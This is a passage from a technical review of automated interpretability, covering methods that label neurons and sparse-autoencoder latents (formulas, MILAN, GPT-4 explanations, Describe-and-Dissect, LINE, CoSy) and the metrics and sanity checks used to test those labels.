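where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c appears in the image and w is its weight. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression that favours small and zero weights identifies promising concepts. A second search then adds them one at a time, up to a maximum of ten, and stops when another concept would barely improve the prediction. The fit uses the full range of activations, not just the top 0.5%.

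The weaker activations matter because they account for most of a unit's effect. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so methods that use only the top activations miss its response to the animals.

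On images not used for fitting, activations predicted from linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of units in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. A harder test replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures the effect on the network's output. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation. Linear explanations scored 0.07, more than three times the best earlier method's score but still close to zero. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation, but they accept that the low score could also be due to weak explanations or the model that turns them into predictions.

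Unlike formulas, weighted sums also can't make the effect of one concept depend on another. In the water example, the sum "water minus blue" predicts a negative response to a blue sky, while the formula "water AND NOT blue" predicts no response. Oikarinen and Weng's version also works on whole images and ignores where in the image the unit fires.

La Rosa and colleagues keep the logical formulas but handle weaker activations differently, dividing each unit's activations into five ranges and searching for a three-concept formula in each. When they inspected 128 units of a ResNet-18, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across the five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using the highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng reasonably object that fifteen interacting concepts per unit are hard to understand.

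### Masks drawn by a model

All these combinations depend on the quality of the list. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method replaces human outlines with outlines from a segmentation model. On a standard set of labelled scenes, this made little difference to the scores. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. The explanations differed more, sharing only 56% of their concepts in that range.

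The method is most useful for images that nobody has outlined. La Rosa and Gilpin explained 2,048 units of a bird-species classifier using bird photographs and a typed list of species, colours, shapes and body parts. The older approach had to use labelled pictures of everyday scenes and produced explanations such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, for a network trained only on birds. One hundred participants rated how many of the concepts in each explanation were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Explanations from the typed list averaged 4.30, and those from the scene labels averaged 1.51.

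Users can also add missing concepts to the list. One unit in the network that recognises places seemed to detect shop windows, which weren't on the list, and its explanation was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and ran the search again. The new explanation included them and scored higher, but a person still had to look at the images to identify what was missing.

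The method also depends on the list being complete. A human annotator can leave a pixel unlabelled, but the segmentation model must assign each pixel to one of the listed concepts. If "whiskers" is missing, the model may assign whisker pixels to "fur". A unit that detects whiskers will then overlap more with "fur" than it should, which raises the score of the wrong label. A low best score is therefore a less reliable warning that the right concept is missing.

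La Rosa and Gilpin add "background" and "other" to catch pixels that fit none of the other concepts, but how well this works depends on how the segmentation model was trained. They also warn that adding one concept can change the masks of others in the same group. Segmentation models are also weak on abstract properties such as patterns, because developers usually train them on prompts like "a photo of a cat". The model is therefore likely to do worst on concepts like vertical rails, which are also the most likely to be missing from a list.

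### How often beam search falls short

A formula may also be poor because the search missed a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, November 2025) presents a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU, within limits on its length and form. For each partial formula, the search calculates upper and lower bounds on the IoU that adding more concepts could produce. It discards a partial formula if its upper bound is below an IoU that another formula is guaranteed to reach, so it never discards the best formula.

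They compared the results with those of beam search, using formulas of up to three Broden concepts. The IoUs below are averages over the units for which the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Units where beam search fell short | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

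The differences in IoU are small, and some disagreements involve no difference. In 27% of the DenseNet cases, the two formulas joined the same concepts in different ways and had the same IoU. Beam search was therefore not the main reason for the low scores in these networks.

The way a formula joins its concepts can change its meaning. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that claim. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, and the dataset does have pictures of flowers in dining rooms to test it.

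With Broden's concepts, the optimal search takes about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. A faster beam search that uses some of the same estimates takes about two minutes. The optimal search can be much slower for units with an IoU below 0.04, because many formulas have almost equally low scores. These are often the units where someone suspects a missing concept.

### What no formula can build

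Formulas work well when the list contains the parts of a concept but not the whole. For example, "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" is a reasonable definition of a bathroom fixture, and it matches its unit with an IoU of 0.16. Formulas fail when the list doesn't include the property that matters.

Suppose 1,000 cells have the labels "bird" and "brown" and no others. The unit fires on only 100 of them, where a sharply focused feather meets a blurred background. A formula that combines labels with AND, OR and NOT can't separate these 100 cells from the other 900, because all 1,000 have the same labels. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 pose this problem.

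The same reasoning gives a ceiling on the IoU that any formula built from these labels, however long, can reach on these images. One can compute it by grouping cells with identical labels, ranking the groups by the share of their cells that activate the unit, and adding groups from the top until the IoU stops rising. If the ceiling is low, a better search won't find a good formula. A high ceiling is less informative, because a long list of concepts produces many tiny groups, and some of them will fit the unit by accident.

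This limit remains even with more expressive logic. Concept induction learns logical descriptions that can draw on background knowledge, such as a hierarchy of classes taken from Wikipedia, and checks them on newly retrieved images. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) notes that these descriptions identify the objects that activate a neuron but not the visual properties responsible.

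A long OR formula can hide the fact that the right concept is not on the list, because it can name things that often have the missing property. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" has an IoU of 0.12, well above the usual cut-off. But someone who took it literally would expect the unit to respond to the wheels of a bus and to ignore a fence with vertical rails. The formula alone doesn't show whether a unit detects one unnamed property or a real mixture of things.

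### Checking a long formula against chance

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) raises the concern that the small IoUs in this kind of work could be due to chance. It scores a formula by the probability that a random image that fits the formula activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a standard statistical test gives a p-value. However, the test assumes that someone chose the formula before seeing the activations. Here, a search has already used them to pick the best of thousands of candidates, so the p-value will be too low.

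A fairer check repeats the whole search on scrambled data:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best IoU.
2. Give each image the unit's mask from a different, randomly chosen image. The masks keep their sizes, shapes and positions but lose their connection to what the images show.
3. Run the same search again, with the same list and maximum length, and record the best IoU.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times and compare the real score with the scrambled ones.

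If the real score beats all 100 scrambled scores, chance would produce this only about 1% of the time. With the two-minute search, the check takes about three and a half hours per unit. If the language neuron's formula about nouns fits almost everything, as it seems to, the check would expose it, because such a formula scores about the same after scrambling. Like any test against chance, the check would still pass "fur" for the whisker detector.

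La Rosa and colleagues also ran their search on untrained networks, where it returned formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" for every activation range. In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were of this kind, compared with none for the highest. Yet the mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, so the least informative formulas had the best scores. A formula that also appears for untrained units should not count as evidence of what a trained unit has learned, whatever its IoU.

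A formula can also pass as a whole while some of its terms add nothing. Comparing the rise in IoU from each added concept with the rise at the same step in the scrambled searches can reveal these terms. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposes a different way to decide when to stop adding concepts, based on detection accuracy, the share of the formula's cells that activate the unit. In the water example, "AND NOT blue" raises it from 30% to 45%. An OR term that brings in one hit for every 15 misses would raise an IoU of 0.05 but lower a detection accuracy of 30%.

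## Having a language model write the description

An open-ended description can refer to vertical rails, which formulas built from Broden's labels cannot express because the dataset has no label for them. The writer of the description chooses the words after examining what activates the unit. Since 2022, researchers have had other networks write such descriptions, first purpose-built captioning models and then general-purpose language models.

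### Captions learned from people

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) presented MILAN, which writes captions for units in image networks. For about 20,000 units from seven networks, they showed people the image regions that activated each unit most and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each unit, and the researchers trained a captioning model on the descriptions.

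To describe a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, marks the regions of strong activation and generates 50 candidate captions. It returns the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where d is the description and E is the set of marked regions. The first term is high if a person would be likely to write d about these regions. The second penalises captions that people would write about almost any unit. CLIP-Dissect scores the words on its list in much the same way, but MILAN has no list.

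One unit fires on grass near animals but not on other grass, and MILAN described it as "grass around animals". Formulas describe this unit badly because the grass has much the same labels whether or not an animal is nearby. The formula "grass AND cow" matches nothing, since no pixel is both.

On four networks left out of its training, MILAN's captions agreed with the human descriptions better than those of earlier methods did. They scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and at most 0.03 for compositional explanations. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because MILAN learned to write from the same kind of annotators, and a chain of ORs doesn't resemble a human phrase even when it is correct. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*,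 later found that the three annotators often disagreed with one another. On 103 units with comparatively consistent annotations, describing every unit with the single word "depictions" matched the human descriptions better overall than MILAN's captions did.

MILAN's mistakes also show that it depends on familiar captions. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, described one unit only as "similar color patterns", and left out the cupcakes when a unit responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

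### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to text without training a special captioning model. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure, which has three steps:

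1. **Explain.** The researchers run 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and give GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most, along with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

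The scores usually came from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, but says that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons are "not very interesting". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The average score in layer 10 was only 0.147, and scores fell further in deeper layers and in larger networks.

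A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description or that the neuron has no short one. Human writers did better than GPT-4, so its descriptions were partly at fault. But Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well, and these averaged 0.718. The search inflated this average by adjusting each direction to raise its score, but the gap between these directions and single neurons is large enough to suggest that single neurons were often the wrong thing to describe.

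Even descriptions with high scores were often inaccurate. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The ten excerpts used for scoring rarely include a word that would reveal such a mistake. Among these neurons, higher scores did not mean more accurate descriptions (the correlation was −0.1).

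GPT-4 had described a familiar category when the neuron responded to only part of it. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it covers everything that activates the unit, and such descriptions tend to get higher simulation scores. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents also tend to be too broad and often ignore polysemanticity.

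Bills and colleagues raised the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, checking how the neuron responded to them and having GPT-4 revise the description. Later systems build on this kind of revision. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, repeatedly revises its descriptions of language-model neurons using their activations, and its descriptions predicted activations better than those written in a single pass. For image networks, Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V that can draw or edit pictures, measure a unit's response and plan another experiment. On artificial units with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those of human experimenters.

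### Describe-and-Dissect

Describe-and-Dissect, a method by Bai and colleagues, collects the images that activate a unit most and adds close crops of the regions responsible. An image-captioning model, BLIP, captions each picture, and GPT-3.5 writes five candidate descriptions of what the captions share. To test these descriptions, the method uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to draw ten pictures for each. It then chooses the description whose pictures activate the unit strongly and resemble the original images.

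New pictures can separate things that occur together in the probe set. If a unit detects whiskers and the candidates are "fur" and "whiskers", close-up drawings of fur should activate it weakly. However, this step raised the average human rating of the descriptions only modestly, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5.

Raters saw a unit's top ten images beside labels from four methods. For a ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's labels averaged 4.15 out of 5, ahead of those from CLIP-Dissect (3.67), MILAN (3.21) and Network Dissection (3.14), and raters chose its label as the best about half the time. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of images may have affected the ratings. They ranked images by average activation over the whole picture, which may have disadvantaged MILAN.

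The advantage disappears on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose class names are known. Describe-and-Dissect's labels had an average similarity of 0.46 to the true names, compared with 0.28 for MILAN, but CLIP-Dissect reached 0.53 on essentially the same test by choosing from 20,000 common words. Bai and colleagues exclude CLIP-Dissect from this comparison because its list may contain the right name or a close relative. That is a fair reason, but it also means that writing freely helps little when a list already has the right word. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP's captions with single words from the same 20,000, the similarity fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. The drawback appeared in the middle layers, where GPT-3.5 sometimes couldn't find what the single words had in common.

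Bai and colleagues are candid about the failures:

- A unit that was polysemantic or hard to interpret received the label "patterned items".
- A unit that probably detects animal ears received a broader label that omitted the ears and wrongly added "resting".
- The method missed a unit that responds to line patterns, because the lines were part of natural scenes and the captions described other things.

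"Patterned items" is the most troubling of these. It probably fits many of the top images, so a rater could accept it, but it doesn't indicate that the unit may respond to several unrelated things. Network Dissection might at least have given such a unit a low score.

The method also gave labels related to fishing to 42% of the units in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies satellite photographs. Deleting all of these units did not change the accuracy for any class. The probe set included everyday pictures as well as satellite images, so the labels may describe how the units respond to pictures that the network was never meant to process.

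### LINE

LINE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues released in April 2026, goes further by letting the results for one description influence the next. It starts with a list, the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and measures the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each class. The five highest-scoring names go onto a scoreboard with five random ones for variety. LINE then repeats a loop, normally ten times:

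1. **Propose.** Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. **Draw.** An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of the concept from varying angles and in varying light.
3. **Measure.** The network under study processes the pictures, and LINE records the unit's activations.
4. **Rescore.** The average activation becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.

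At the end, the language model summarizes the three best concepts, and LINE tests the summary in the same way. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues print the full record for one unit in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. The highest-scoring name on the starting list was "pool table" (0.88), followed by "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model first proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11. It then tried to connect the flat table with the weights and proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. All later proposals scored much lower, including "weighted axis" (0.16), "iron" (0.23) and the final summary, "table-based exercise" (0.66).

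"Weightlifting" is clearly an improvement, but it doesn't explain why pool tables activated the unit more than dumbbells did. The unit might respond to a kind of room that contains both, or to two unrelated things. Neither possibility was tested, because nearly every proposal after step 3 was about weights or bars. Three of the ten steps also went to concepts already on the scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

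They compared LINE with other methods on 100 units from each of six networks. The first measure below, from the CoSy benchmark, is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The second is the correlation between the unit's activations on real photographs and SigLIP's score for how well the label fits each photograph.

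| Source of the label | Drawn pictures beat random photographs | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Best name on LINE's starting scoreboard | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| INVERT, formula of three concepts | 0.88 | 0.051 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

INVERT, Bykov and colleagues' method, chose from ImageNet class names here. LINE beats every alternative on the first measure, but it has about half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect before the language model writes anything. LINE and the benchmark also used the same image generator. When LINE used a different one, its score fell to 0.93, which was still higher than the other methods' scores.

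On real photographs, writing new labels added almost nothing to the starting scoreboard, and a three-concept formula did slightly better than LINE. The correlations are all tiny, far below the 0.19 that Oikarinen and Weng reported for CLIP-Dissect's labels in a similar test, so the ranking is more informative than the values. The loop seems good at finding what activates a unit most, which is what it optimises, but not at describing the unit's whole behaviour.

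Describe-and-Dissect does worst on the first measure, although human raters had preferred it. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to its use of cropped images, which can lead to broad labels such as "various perched creatures". Such a label may fit ten photographs, but new drawings of perched creatures can easily lack whatever activates the unit. On real photographs, Describe-and-Dissect produced the best labels of any single-label method for both networks trained on places.

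### How often the starting list was beaten

The language model wrote the winning label for 25% of units on average, and for up to 44% in some cases. For those units, a label from outside the starting list scored higher than any label LINE had taken from that list. This is direct evidence that a list of 1,000 names misses better labels, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the units detect concepts absent from the list.

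Some of the new labels barely differ from ones already on the list. For one unit, LINE chose "barber's chair", with a score of 2.16, over ImageNet's "barber chair", with 2.12. With only five pictures per concept, a difference that small could easily be chance, and each extra proposal makes it more likely that a new label will outscore the list by luck. Other winning labels are hard to take literally. LINE labelled one unit "longhorned vehicle", where CLIP-Dissect had chosen "elk" and INVERT "antelope". The unit responded more strongly to pictures generated from LINE's label than to random photographs 95% of the time, perhaps because the generator drew horns.

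Shrinking the list is a better test of whether a language model can supply missing concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the starting names and ran LINE again on 50 units per network. The loop recovered much, but not all, of what the missing names would have provided. The language model supplied up to 58% of the winning labels, and the probability that drawn pictures beat random photographs fell by at most 0.06. But that probability is often close to 1, so it can hide a loss. In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pictures of the full-list labels activated the units by 5.6 standard deviations more than random photographs did, compared with 3.7 for the short list.

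### What stays closed

A language model can describe a concept that isn't on any list, but these methods always return an answer. LINE's instructions require the model to give exactly one concept at every step, and Describe-and-Dissect prompts it for a label of one to five words that covers most of the captions. Neither prompt lets the model report that the images have nothing in common. Readers may also be less likely to doubt a fluent phrase than a low-scoring word from a list.

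The language model writing the description is also limited to human words, and usually to very few of them. OpenAI notes that a neuron could represent a single concept that people "don't understand or have words for". The high-low frequency detectors are easier to describe because one sentence is enough, but three words probably wouldn't be. An image generator given the label "bokeh photograph" would draw sharp objects against blurred backgrounds. These pictures contain the boundary the unit detects and would probably activate it, so the label could score well even though it covers only the blurred side.

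Most of the evidence for these descriptions comes from the unit's strongest activations. MILAN uses 15 images, and GPT-4 received the top 20 of 50,000 excerpts. LINE gives its language model concept names and scores instead of photographs, but the search still moves towards whatever activates the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng found that the strongest activations account for little of a unit's total effect on the network, so a description can fit the top images perfectly and still omit most of what the unit does.

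The describing models are also biased toward familiar categories. Captioning models learn from people's descriptions of pictures, and people tend to mention objects before textures or spatial relations. Bai and colleagues found cases in early layers where the captioner BLIP-2 missed simple visual properties that the older BLIP had picked up. LINE has a similar bias because its starting names are mostly animals and objects. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a unit whose feature was unrelated to any of these names. The search ended at "graduation attire" and, in their view, never found the right concept.

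In vision, a proposal can only succeed if the image generator can draw it. "Weighted axis" scored 0.16, perhaps because the unit doesn't respond to weighted axes, or perhaps because the generator failed to draw one. Inspecting the pictures can reveal a failed drawing, but extra content that the label doesn't mention is harder to notice. A generator asked for "cat" will also draw whiskers, so a whisker detector could be labeled "cat".

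Better describing models should help with some of this. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose as the describing model became more capable, and LINE uses a small one. But a better model still can't describe weak activations it isn't shown, or make an image generator draw a pattern the generator has never learned.

### Choosing between lists, formulas and writing

The methods differ greatly in cost. The times below come from different machines, so only the large differences matter.

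| Method | Reported time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Under 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 |
| Network Dissection | Over 4 hours for the same five layers |
| Describe-and-Dissect | About 39 seconds per unit |
| Compositional explanations | About 2 minutes per unit with the faster search, 96 with the ordinary one |
| LINE | 6 to 9 minutes per unit |

Drawing pictures takes 88% of LINE's time. Its reported speed for a ResNet-50 is 411 seconds per unit, so describing the 2,048 units in that network's last hidden layer would take nearly ten days on one processor. The problem is larger for language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that sparse autoencoders for the bigger Llama 3.1 models could easily produce hundreds of millions of latents, so even a few seconds for each would add up to years on one processor.

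Lists and formulas are also more reproducible. The same images, list and settings normally give the same label, while LINE's language model samples its words at random and may propose something else on a second run. Formulas have precise meanings too, while a description in words may itself need explaining. Huang and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better.

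A list is better for a first survey of a whole network or for comparing several networks. A formula is better when labelled data already contain the parts of the concept and someone needs an exact claim that others can check. Having a language model write the description is worth the effort for a smaller number of important units, especially when the listed labels score poorly or the concept involves a relation, such as grass near animals.

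Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that LINE may struggle with specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs, because the language model and the image generator may lack the relevant concepts. For medical scans, a list of concepts drawn up by a radiologist would probably be more useful, even though it is closed.

Zaigrajew and colleagues' advice to report the full list of scores is sensible whichever method produces the label, because someone who saw only "weightlifting" would not learn about the pool tables.

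## Testing a description against the unit

A description can fail in two ways. The unit may stay inactive on inputs that fit the description, or it may fire on inputs that don't. Any test therefore has to check for both failures.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that detects pets fires on the first three. Precision is the share of images matching the description that also activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating images that match the description. The IoU here counts whole images instead of pixels.

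| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every dog activates the unit, so "dog" has perfect precision even though it is too narrow. "Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, because every activating image shows an animal. For the whisker detector, "fur" scored low on both, with a precision of 6% and a recall of 30%. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, so readers may need to check which share a paper reports.

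*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a description with low precision for a latent in a sparse autoencoder. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions, labels the latent as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Texts written to fit a narrower description, naming the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it strongly. *FADE* (2025) finds that this problem is worse in larger autoencoders. Their latents are narrower, so texts written from a slightly wrong description are less likely to activate them.

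Low precision doesn't always mean the description is bad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using their descriptions. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent, asked for ten similar texts and counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 in the usual automatic test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

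Human annotators judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same verdict on 83% of actual activating snippets. The quality of the new texts therefore does not explain the failures. For such latents, a description can fit every known example and still fail on new text, however carefully someone words it. The study covers only about a fifth of the latents sampled, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare ones and those that stopped firing when they shortened the snippets.

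### CoSy

Measuring precision requires inputs that fit the description, and a freely written description rarely matches the labels in any dataset. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, in *CoSy*, solve this by generating the inputs. The method has three steps:

1. An image generator draws pictures from the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the researcher records the unit's average activation on each image.
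3. Two scores compare the activations on the drawn pictures with those on the control photographs.

One score is the area under the curve (AUC), the CoSy measure used in LINE's results. Suppose three photographs give activations of 1, 2 and 6, and two drawn pictures give 5 and 7. The drawn picture activates the unit more than the photograph in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. The other score, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation on the drawn pictures minus the average on the photographs, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. It measures how much more strongly the drawn pictures activate the unit, which the AUC does not measure.

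Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on 50 output units from each of four image classifiers. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen class names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. This shows that it can reject a completely wrong description, but a random class name is much easier to reject than "dog" for a unit that detects spaniels.

In hidden layers near the output of six networks, labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, while MILAN's descriptions had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of MILAN's descriptions were phrases like "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into images with a generator, so the low scores may partly reflect poor images. This problem seriously limits the test for units whose concept is missing from ordinary lists, because their best descriptions may be just as abstract.

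CoSy also barely measures recall. Suppose a unit responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and its description is "dog face". Every generated image of a dog face may activate the unit strongly, giving an AUC near 1. A few cupcakes among thousands of control photographs would hardly lower the AUC, so the description could omit half of what the unit detects and still score well.

Human ratings of a unit's top images usually have the opposite weakness, because they measure only recall. A broad label such as "various perched creatures" can therefore score badly on CoSy even when raters score it highly.

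### Which scores notice a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by damaging correct descriptions. Their Missing Labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit the correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. Their Extra Labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. A useful metric should give the damaged version a lower score.

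They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The percentages below are for the real units.

| Metric | Score fell when labels were removed | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, as in human ratings of top images | 99% | 0% |
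| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 53% | 100% |
| MAD, as CoSy uses it | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity has a separate flaw, since adding a constant to a unit's activations can change its score a lot. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a metric is good.

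The failures occur mainly because most units rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. The description's accuracy is 99.9%, because it correctly excludes the other 9,980 inputs, but its precision is only 50%.

Test sets with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs can be just as misleading. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of a million texts. A tester samples 50 active texts, 45 of which fit the description, and 50 inactive texts, one of which fits. The description correctly classifies 94% of the sample. But if the same rates hold for all million texts, it fits 900 active texts and about 20,000 inactive ones, so the latent fires on only about 4% of the texts that fit. Weighting the sampled texts by how common each group is corrects the bias, although an estimate based on one text out of 50 is very rough.

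The same bias affects the mix of top and random excerpts that Bills and colleagues used for simulation scoring. Correlation passes both tests on uniformly sampled inputs but fails the Extra Labels test on this mix. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that many high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 neurons were inaccurate.

CoSy fails the Missing Labels test partly because it treats all the control photographs as lacking the concept, although some may contain it. Under that assumption, a metric sensitive to missing labels would penalise correct descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having another model check every image for the concept, including the control photographs. Another option is to measure precision with drawn pictures and recall with human ratings, and combine them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A description with perfect precision but a recall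 of 0.5 would score 0.67.

The test items may also reveal the answers. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2, texts where the unit was inactive had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while texts where it was active had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, without using the description, reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

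The rule needed the number of marks in the inactive texts as an input, and Chen doesn't show that the language models used this clue. Removing the clue left one model's score unchanged, and there is no evidence that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that doesn't use the description can do better. A simple control is to swap descriptions between units. On texts cut to remove clues about position, predictions from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations, compared with 0.013 for swapped descriptions.

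### Good scores from random networks

Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance. For others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, or used the models as they were before training.

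Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, while the gap between versions was wider in the smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. A random network still processes the word "coffee" in a fairly consistent way, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it, and "the word coffee" would be a correct description. Latents from the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A high score therefore shows that a description predicts when a latent fires. It doesn't show that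 training created the distinction or that the network uses it, and it is especially weak evidence for either when the description amounts to a single word.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained language models and made parts of the autoencoders random. In one version, they kept each latent's output direction close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning. Descriptions of its latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. When they completely froze the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Training the autoencoder therefore mattered, but the usual score doesn't always show how much training is needed.

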